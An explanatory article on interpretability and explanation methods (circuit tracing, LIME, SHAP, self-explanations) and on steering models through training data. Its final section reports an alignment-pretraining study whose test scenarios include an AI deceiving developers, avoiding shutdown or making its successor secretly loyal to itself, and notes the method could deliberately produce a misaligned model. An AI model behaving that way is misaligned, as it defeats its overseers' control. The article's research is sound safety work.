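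The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, and the way to test it is to intervene. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt while replacing some of its activations with those from another. Suppose that they suspect a component of carrying the location of landmarks. They measure the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", which is 5 after a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −3 after one about the Colosseum. They then run the Colosseum prompt with that component's activations copied from the Eiffel Tower run, and the difference rises to 3. The patch has recovered

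(3 − (−3)) / (5 − (−3)) = 0.75

of the gap between the two prompts. That is good evidence that the component carries much of the relevant information.

Ablation is a similar test in which researchers set a component's activations to zero, or to their average, and measure how much the behaviour deteriorates. A large drop shows that the component is necessary for the behaviour. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, they replace the activations of everything outside it. They should also check unrelated behaviours, because damaging an important component may make the model worse at everything.

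Ablation results are easier to interpret when disabling a component impairs the model's behaviour. If nothing changes, the component may have been irrelevant, or another part of the network may have done the same job. This redundancy is one reason clean results are rare. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is seldom small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour being studied.

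### How far the evidence goes

The same survey gives three warnings about what such findings can support. One is that a method can reconstruct a model's activations without reconstructing its computation. An autoencoder or transcoder can produce the right activations in a different way from the model, just as the lender's formula and its ensemble produced identical scores in different ways. In circuit tracing, the exact match on a single prompt is weak evidence because the corrections guarantee it. When Ameisen and colleagues used the transcoder's outputs without those corrections, the replacement had the same most likely next token as the original, a fairly small model with 18 layers, on only about half of the prompts.

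Researchers can check how much useful information a reconstruction keeps by putting it back into the model. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with a layer's activations removed and 2.4 with the reconstructed activations in their place. The reconstruction then avoids 3.6 of the 4.0 points of error that removing the activations adds, or 90%. This shows that later layers can use the reconstruction on that kind of text, but not that the model builds its activations from the dictionary's features.

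A circuit can also be sufficient without being complete. Suppose researchers use a few hundred two-digit sums to find a circuit for addition, and the circuit reproduces the model's answers to all of them. The model may still use other components for longer numbers, for sums written out in words, or as a backup for the same sums. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how much of the model they searched. Others can check a claim such as "We found no such circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores." Claiming that no such circuit exists goes well beyond the evidence and can create false confidence about safety.

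A plausible feature may not be one the model uses. A feature may be active on every passage about tax and on nothing else, but have no influence on what the model writes about tax. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, have the same weakness. Madsen and colleagues cite work by Ravichander and colleagues showing that probes can detect information that a model encodes but does not use for its task. A good label or an accurate probe shows that the information is present, but researchers need an intervention to show that the model relies on it.

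Even a careful study with interventions may be wrong or incomplete. Researchers have spent several years studying small networks that learn group operations, such as combining two reshufflings of a set of objects into one. These should be favourable cases, since the task has an exact mathematical description and the networks are tiny by current standards. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, which describes the elements of a group as matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that includes them. Barez and colleagues conclude that a mechanistic account is the best explanation of the current evidence and that rival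 explanations may fit that evidence equally well. If that holds for networks this simple, a final account of how a language model writes an essay seems unlikely.

### Models built to be readable

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by changing the model instead of analysing it afterwards. One approach is to force most of the weights to zero during training. This gives neurons clearer meanings and makes circuits much smaller, but training becomes unstable and hard to scale up. Another is to limit how many earlier tokens each attention head can attend to. Draye and colleagues did this to a trained language model and found that it performed almost as well as before, which suggests that many of its attention patterns were redundant.

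A concept bottleneck goes further by fixing some of the labels in advance. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for classifiers, which had to predict a set of concepts chosen by people and then use only those concepts to reach an answer. The most ambitious application to language is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model that the company Guide Labs described in August 2026. It starts with a block of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, using the text before the block as context, so unlike most language models it does not always write one token at a time.

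Its concept layer sits between the transformer and the step that assigns a score to each possible token. The layer splits the transformer's final activations into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual.

Each concept has its own direction, and its contribution to h is that direction multiplied by the concept's strength. Because the scoring step is linear, any token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts. If the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" has a strength of 0.8, and each unit of strength adds 2.5 to the score of the token "olive", the concept contributes 2.0 to that score. At this last step, Steerling-8B can be broken down into terms as easily as the lender's formula, though it has many more of them. However, an ordinary transformer computes the strength of 0.8, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

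Guide Labs had to label the known concepts before training. It used a language model to tag a large sample of text, grouped nearly 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then marked which of these concepts were present in each of about 11 billion passages of training text, and Steerling-8B learned to predict those marks alongside the missing tokens.

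To check the labels, Guide Labs showed people lists of words typical of a concept's passages and asked them to rate how well various names fitted, from 1 to 5, without telling them where the names came from. The library's own labels averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and labels borrowed from similar concepts 2.72. The comparison covered only 34 concepts, and it tested whether a label fits the text rather than the direction inside the model. For the directions, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well the tokens that each one promotes match its label, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. If a direction labelled "sports" also carried information about gender, its calculated contribution to a token's score would still be exact, but the label would omit part of its meaning.

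### What Steerling-8B can attribute, and at what cost

Steerling-8B offers three kinds of attribution for a passage it has generated. One of these, concept attribution, adds up each concept's contributions to the passage's token scores and ranks the concepts by their totals. The directions used to compute these scores can also be used to steer the model.

Input attribution in Steerling-8B estimates how much each prompt token affected the output by comparing the token with a mask. It moves from the mask to the real token in small steps and averages the effect on the output along the way. Masks appeared throughout the model's training, so a mask is a reasonable way to represent missing information. Many other explanation methods replace a word with a blank or a zero that the model has never encountered, so they partly measure its response to unfamiliar input. However, the blends of mask and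 token used in the intermediate steps did not appear in Steerling-8B's training either.

Training-data attribution finds passages in the training data that resemble the output. Madsen and colleagues say this shows similarity, not causation, so a retrieved passage may have had no effect on what the model wrote. They argue that the similarity is meaningful by construction if the model's own encoder computes it. In practice, a different model encoded the stored passages, and a small trained network has to translate between the two. Their accuracy test took its queries from the stored passages themselves, so it measured the search but not the translation. The search found the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time.

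Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison does not isolate the effect of readability on performance, since the models also differ in their data and in how they generate text. Guide Labs made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer slightly changed the relationship between computing power and prediction error, and the change did not grow with scale. The layer also makes up a smaller share of all weights in larger models, falling from about 89% in a model with a 10-million-weight transformer to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

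An experiment by Guide Labs suggests that making the model completely readable would reduce its performance further. Removing the residual forced every prediction through the concepts, but performance fell enough that the company decided to keep it.

Nobody has named the model's roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one. Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 0.876 of the model's token scores and the residual for the rest, but this figure combines known and unknown concepts. If the known concepts contributed 1 point to a prediction, the unknown ones 8 and the residual 1, the prediction would score 0.9, although only a tenth of it had a label. The share of the output that people can read in words is therefore at most 0.876, and may be far lower.

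### How much of a frontier model can be read?

As of late 2026, published methods can interpret fragments of the most capable models, but nobody knows what proportion of a model those fragments make up. Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger of partial coverage with an example in which an analysis examines 30% of a model's computations, but they have to assume that such a share could be measured.

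The computation required is one obstacle. Training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion weights can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and according to the survey, the method is intractable for frontier models. Sparse autoencoders and probes require less computation, but they show only which information is present at one location, not how the model uses it.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which makes patching experiments harder to interpret. Each feed-forward block in these models consists of smaller blocks called experts, from 8 to 256 or more, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If researchers patch an activation in one layer, the routers in later layers may choose different experts. Researchers then can't easily tell whether the output changed because of the information they inserted or because different experts processed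 the token.

Most circuits explain the choice of only one token. A frontier model may produce many thousands of tokens while working on a task, and researchers have no reliable way to combine the circuits for individual tokens into an explanation of the whole output. Circuit tracing also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the text and not another. Some of the concepts a model uses may have no name in any human language.

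A newer approach is to train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The describing model is usually a copy of the one under study, and copies tend to do better than other models. The approach is much easier to apply to a large model than tracing circuits by hand, but a fluent description may come from the describing model's general knowledge rather than from the activations. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that a describing model could do well on standard tests of the approach without access to the activations. Karvonen and colleagues, also in 2026, gave such tools to AI agents that had to predict how a model would behave in altered situations. These agents did no better than agents that had only read transcripts of the model's outputs.

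## What do model-agnostic explanations show, and what do they leave out?

Model-agnostic methods query a model and use its responses to briefly explain one output, for example by listing the inputs that mattered most. A short explanation has to omit most of what the model does, sometimes including what the reader wanted to know.

### How LIME explains a single output

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates a complicated model with a simple one, but only for inputs close to the one in question. Suppose a classifier has labelled a film review as negative and an analyst wants to know which words were responsible. The software works through five steps:

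1. It describes the review as a list of ones, one for each word. Deleting a word turns its 1 into a 0. For a photograph, the units are patches of similar pixels.
2. It creates thousands of variants of the review by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the classifier f on each variant z and records the output f(z).
4. It gives each variant a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between the variant and the original review x. A small σ means that only very close variants count.
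5. It fits a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few words, to the recorded outputs.

The fitted model is the one that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

and z′ is the variant's list of ones and zeros. L measures how badly g imitates the classifier near the original review, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. In the usual version, Ω is 0 for an explanation of up to K words and infinite for a longer one. If the word "dull" ends up with a weight of 0.3, deleting it should lower the probability of a negative label by about 0.3.

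*Why Should I Trust You?* tested LIME on readable classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so the researchers knew which words LIME should find. Its explanations recovered more than 90% of them. LIME works less well when the model's behaviour changes sharply even close to the input, because no weighted sum will fit it. The units chosen for the explanation can also be unsuitable. If a model labels sepia-tinted photographs "retro", deleting patches won't reveal this, because every patch has the tint.

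### How Shapley values divide up an output

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models in a method called SHAP, which treats the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

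where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. The last bracket is therefore the change in that average when input i also takes its actual value. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The values always add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. Software usually estimates them because calculating them exactly is slow. A model with 30 inputs has 2²⁹ (about 537 million) sets S for each input.

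### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two banks score card payments for fraud. Each checks for two warning signs, a foreign seller and an unusually large amount, and blocks any payment that scores 4 or more.

| Flags present | Bank A's score | Bank B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign only | 0 | 5 |
| Large only | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

A customer makes a large payment to a foreign seller, and both banks give it a score of 10. We can calculate the Shapley values using a payment with neither flag as the reference. At Bank A, the first flag adds nothing and the second adds 10. Each flag comes first in half of the orders, so its value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. At Bank B, each flag adds 5 in either order. The explanation is "foreign 5, large 5" at both banks.

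The customer now tries a large payment to a domestic seller. Bank A's score falls to 0 and the payment goes through, but Bank B's score falls to 5 and the payment fails again. Anyone who took the explanation to mean that removing a flag removes 5 points would have been wrong about Bank A. The Shapley values correctly divide the 10 points, but they don't show that Bank A's flags only count together.

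LIME can give the same answer. If all four combinations of flags have equal weight, the best fit for Bank A is

−2.5 + 5 × foreign + 5 × large,

so each flag again gets 5. For Bank B, the fit is 5 × foreign + 5 × large. The second fit is exact, while the first is wrong by 2.5 points for every combination, so an analyst who reports the error along with the weights gives the reader some warning. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests showing users an estimate of this kind.

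LIME's numbers also depend on the weighting. If a combination's weight halves with each flag removed, Bank A's flags get 6.7 each and Bank B's still get 5. As the weighting becomes narrower, Bank A's figures approach 10, the actual drop in its score when one flag is removed. The right weighting would therefore have separated the two banks, but the customer would have to know which weighting the analyst had used.

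Shapley values can mislead even about whether an input matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss a model with two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Whenever x₁ is 1, the output is 1, whatever x₂ is. When x₁ is 0, the output is 1.5 if x₂ is 1 and −0.5 if x₂ is 0. To explain the output for x₁ = x₂ = 1, we need the average over all four cases, which is 0.75, the average with x₁ fixed, which is 1, and the average with x₂ fixed, which is 1.25. Then

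φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
φ₂ = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

Here x₁ settles the output but gets 0, while x₂ gets all the credit despite making no difference. A reader who sees a 0 will naturally conclude that the input had no effect, though a defender of Shapley values could reply that x₂ does matter when x₁ is 0, and that the values average over those cases by design. Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping Shapley's formula and replacing v(S) with a function based on which inputs are enough to guarantee the output.

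### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. Bank A could tell the customer, "If the seller had been domestic, we would have accepted the payment." Bank B would have to say that both flags would have to be absent. Counterfactuals therefore show the difference that the Shapley values hid, and anyone with query access can check them by submitting the altered payment. They also suit people who want to know "what could be changed to obtain a different outcome" (Zhong, 2026, *GFGE*).

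Several counterfactuals may be true of the same decision, and whoever provides the explanation can choose among them. If either a higher income or a different nationality would have reversed a loan applicant's refusal, the lender has an obvious reason to mention only income. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that this choice allows providers to make a model look fairer than it is.

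### What the impossibility results prove

The two banks are a single hand-made example, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same problem applies across a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the model's slope along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's values add up to the model's output minus its average output for the reference inputs. If a model adds up separate functions of each input, a linear method gives each input the value it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood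 with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

Suppose a model predicts a drug's benefit from its dose, and the reference is a dose of 0 with a benefit of 0. At 60 milligrams, the predicted benefit is 8. Since dose is the only input, a complete method must give it a value of 8 − 0 = 8. The curve might still be rising at 60 milligrams, or it might have peaked at 50 and be falling. The value is 8 in both cases, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to raise the dose. The general proof works similarly. Whatever the model does near the input, someone can change the model's behavior far from the input to make the method give any value.

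The theorem expresses this as a limit on tests. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as an input increases. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a falling model and specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which the test does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no test of this kind is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

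This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the models it depends on, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-input curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether the attributions showed which way to move an input, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. LIME and methods based on the model's slope could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

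They propose deciding what one wants to know and querying the model about exactly that. The doctor can run the model at 59 and 61 milligrams and compare the results. This needs no more access to the model than SHAP does, so the theorem counts against a way of summarising a model's behaviour, not against testing the model from outside.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when some inputs carry nearly the same information. A computer has checked the proof. For example, one model may rely on years of schooling and an equally accurate one on age at leaving school. A faithful ranking would put a different input first for each model, but a stable ranking would be the same for both, and a complete ranking couldn't leave the pair unranked. If a lender retrains its model every month, the main reason it gives an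 applicant may therefore change even though its decisions hardly do.

Methods may also disagree about a single model. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applied four of them to one network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. A method based on slopes ranked the patient's family history of diabetes first, while SHAP ranked blood glucose first. SHAP counted body mass index against the diagnosis, and LIME counted it in favour. These methods measure different things, so the contradiction doesn't prove that any of them has failed, but a patient who received only one explanation would not know that the methods disagreed.

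### Explanations that hide a discriminatory rule

More troublingly, a model's owner can make these methods fail on purpose. LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial cases, made by randomly altering a person's details, and these often combine details in ways that no real person does. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this with a model that discriminates in real cases but not in artificial ones.

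They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, US communities and German borrowers, using models that decided real cases purely by race or gender. LIME still ranked a harmless input first in 91% to 100% of cases when the disguise relied on only one such input. SHAP was harder to fool. The disguise removed race or gender from first place in 67% to 100% of cases, and the models built to fool SHAP matched the openly discriminatory ones on only 75% to 91% of real cases.

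In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the defendants' records and got nearly identical results. They also found that multiplying LIME's and SHAP's scores together made the bias harder to hide, although they did not test this against a disguise designed to fool the combination. Rawal and colleagues check an explanation using only real cases, measuring how well its top-ranked inputs predict the model's outputs for similar real people. They report that this test detected this kind of disguise every time.

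That success does not guarantee protection against other disguises. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a developer can still make an unfair model look fair if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and doesn't inspect the model itself. Counting decisions in real cases is a cruder check that needs no explanations, but it would have immediately exposed the disguised models that fooled LIME, because they gave one result to every African American defendant and the opposite result to everyone else.

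### Should readable models replace explained ones?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on such explanations at all, because an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original model perfectly, it could replace that model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the people affected don't know whether theirs is one of them.

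An explanation may reproduce every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Inspecting the model could settle the dispute, but its owner keeps it secret.

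Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. Long questionnaires also create more chances for typing errors. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the results well enough to correct the data improved performance more.

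A partial explanation can still be useful for a limited purpose. In an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment was small and had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, but the partial explanations did expose the classifier's reliance on snow.

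Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" also applies only to explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. The statement "If the seller had been domestic, we would have accepted the payment" is exactly true of Bank A. It can be correct without reproducing the model because it describes only one change to one payment, though readers may draw broader conclusions from it than it supports.

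Another reply is that some tasks have no readable model of equal accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, say that rules and linear models compete well on simpler problems but tend to fall behind on complex ones. They support this with an illustrative chart that doesn't plot measured results, and Rudin criticises a similar chart for having no data behind it. Still, her own evidence comes mainly from tables of meaningful quantities such as age and past convictions. For open-ended writing, the alternative would have to be a readable language model, and even Steerling-8B is only partly readable. Rudin's case is therefore much more convincing for bail and credit decisions than for chatbots.

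The third reply is that some people who need an explanation cannot choose the model. Rudin acknowledges that companies profit from keeping models secret and sees policy as the only way around this. A legislator can require readable models, but an auditor with query-only access or a rejected applicant has to deal with the model the company chose. An imperfect explanation may be the only one they can get.

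### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The students in the wolf experiment had to recognise a bad model. Users of AI more often have a model that is usually right and need to notice when it is wrong. Recent experiments suggest that explanations help little with this and often make people more likely to accept the model's answer.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. Some participants also saw its explanations, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no detectable difference to participants' accuracy, but they led people to follow the AI more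 often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Even an improvement in accuracy would not have shown that the explanations helped people spot the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 75 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 60. If explanations lead that person to accept everything the AI says, they will get 75 right without catching any of its 25 errors. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved their decisions by making them follow the advice more often in general, not by helping them tell good advice from bad.

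Some participants in the same study also saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. These details were accurate, but people took agreement between the two assessments as reassurance and followed the AI more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them did not change people's decisions.

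Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, they answered 48.8% correctly but were more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many would probably have done better by accepting its answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in AI answers but no better at telling which were correct.

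One likely reason is that explaining an answer differs from giving evidence for it. A faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer may look as sensible as an account of how it reached a right one. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared a language model's explanations with retrieved passages of text as aids for checking an AI's answers. Both made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy. But the explanations also recommended a verdict, and people who wrongly relied on them missed errors.

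The evidence from medicine is more favourable, though mixed. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinical decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnoses. In one, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on example images. However, most of the studies compared doctors before and after they received help. If that help included both a prediction and an explanation, the prediction may have caused the improvement. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often, but not always, increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in unreliable ones.

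*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a serious exception from a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The students who spotted the snow had studied machine learning and were looking for a fault in the model, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient, which is closer to how people use explanations in practice.

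### Can a language model explain itself?

Users can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. This requires no access to the weights, and the reply is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values. But the model generates the reply as it does any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reply describes the computation behind the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately describe that computation. Language models are trained on a vast number of human explanations, so they can easily produce plausible ones.

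Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, but reasons it writes first become part of the input for the answer and may influence it. Asking for reasons can therefore change the decision that the user wanted to understand. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one ground for doubting such explanations, and adds that a model may give different answers and different reasons when asked exactly the same question again.

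Researchers can test stated reasons by using them to predict what the model will do. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input in a way that should change their own answer. For example, a model that has labelled a review positive might replace "delightful" with "tedious" to make it negative. The explanation passes if the model then labels the edited review negative. The pass rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the correlation between size and success was 0.87. The edits stayed close to the original text, so the larger models were not succeeding by rewriting everything.

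This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that larger models have more insight into their own workings. Anyone who understands English could guess that "tedious" would turn a positive review into a negative one. A larger model may be better at the task, and therefore better at finding edits that ought to change the answer. The study also found that the more faithful explanations agreed more with the reasons people gave, which fits this reading. A harder test would use cases where the model relies on something a sensible person would not expect.

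Other tests alter the explanation instead of the input. In one test, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) slightly edits the model's explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives the model the original question and the edited explanation in a separate session. If the model's answer changes to match, the test counts this as a sign of faithfulness. But a model that follows any explanation it is given would also pass, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its original answer. The same paper uses a second measure that combines three checks, one of which is whether the model classifies a question as unanswerable once the words it marked as important are removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

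Querying a model directly often reveals more about a particular decision than a general faithfulness score does. Suppose a language model rejects a job application and gives too little experience as the reason. The employer can add five years of experience to the application and run it several times, since the answers may vary. If the model still rejects it, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The employer can also restore the original application and change only the candidate's name. If the model then offers an interview, the name affected the decision, even though it was not part of the model's explanation.

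## How far does the choice of training data control a model?

Explanations describe an existing model, but developers can also influence which model they get, chiefly by choosing its training data. They can measure four parts of this control: whether the target behaviour appears, whether other behaviour stays the same, how well they forecast both, and whether the result lasts through further training. For example, fine-tuning the assistant that should answer medical questions in plain language might raise the share of its answers that a lay reader can follow from 40% to 95%, but also raise the share that omit the dosage from 2% to 9%. The target behaviour would then have appeared, with a change in other behaviour. If the developer had forecast 90% and 2%, the forecast was good for the target and bad for the side effect. If a hospital trains the assistant further on its own records and the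 95% falls to 60%, the control did not last.

In published experiments, developers often produce the target behaviour, but they are much worse at avoiding or predicting side effects. The evidence on whether control lasts is mixed.

### Filtering, adding and fine-tuning

Before training, developers can filter the data by removing documents that contain certain keywords or that a classifier flags as unwanted. They can also add documents or repeat existing ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) lists variations such as filtering single tokens instead of whole documents, rewriting unsafe documents as safer narratives, and tagging harmful passages with a special token.

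Documents influence behaviour indirectly, because they mostly describe the world rather than how the model should reply. Fine-tuning data can represent the desired behaviour itself. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) distinguishes demonstrations, which are replies for the model to imitate, from preference judgements, which record which of several replies is best.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the data

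A developer who finds an unwanted behaviour may want to know which training examples caused it. Retraining the model without each of its millions of examples in turn is impractical, but influence functions can estimate how removing an example would change the model.

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average error over n examples. Removing one example, z, changes the weights by approximately

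Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the error on z, and H is the Hessian, a table that records how sharply the average error curves in every direction. If m(θ) measures a behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular reply, the removal changes it by approximately

Δm ≈ (1/n) ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A large negative value means that the reply would be less likely without z, so z helped to produce it.

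The smallest possible model has one weight and gives the same prediction for everyone. Fitted to the numbers 2, 4, 4, 4 and 11, it predicts their average, 5. With the error defined as ½(θ − z)², H is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 5 − 11 = −6. The formula gives a change of −6/5 for removing this example, which would lower the prediction to 3.8. Retraining without it gives 3.5. The estimate is more accurate when each example is a smaller part of the data.

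For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Barez and colleagues list several ways, including a simpler matrix in place of H and methods that use gradients from different points in the training run. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a language model before then. A behaviour may come from thousands of similar documents, none of which matters much by itself. An influence score is therefore a hypothesis about cause, which retraining can test. Because it concerns cause, it is still more relevant to control than Steerling-8B's search, which measures only similarity.

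### Training on stories about AI

One of the clearest demonstrations of control comes from training language models on text about AI. A model is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of its developers or users, for instance by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes such behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on this writing makes models more misaligned.

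Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, at about $35,000 each, and varied only the text about AI. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. For the filtered models, they used a keyword list to remove documents that named an AI company or used a technical AI term, and documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The list flagged 9.3% of the web text. It was deliberately crude and also flagged a news item about a university discussion of military ethics.

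For other models, the researchers added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a risky choice and acts well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles, but not the 1,503 that came from textbooks. The percentages below show how often each model chose the misaligned option. A model that guessed at random would choose it 50% of the time.

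| Training text | Articles, base model | Textbooks, base model | Articles, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% |
| Filtered, aligned documents added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% |
| Unfiltered, aligned documents added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% |
| Unfiltered, misaligned documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% |
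| Unfiltered, misaligned documents added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Among base models, which have not yet had the post-training that turns them into assistants, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Filtering lowered the rate on article questions by about 14 percentage points, while adding aligned documents to unfiltered text lowered it by more than 35. Timing also mattered. Adding documents in the last 1% of base-model training moved the rate to 0.9% or 73.5%, depending on their content, so a developer could also use the method to make a misaligned model.

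The improvement extended to the textbook questions, which had no matching documents, though they had the same format as the other questions and covered similar risks. Less closely related text worked much less well. Fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, produced poor results. The models were too small for realistic tests of conduct, so the percentages describe which option a model picks, not what it would do with access to real tools.

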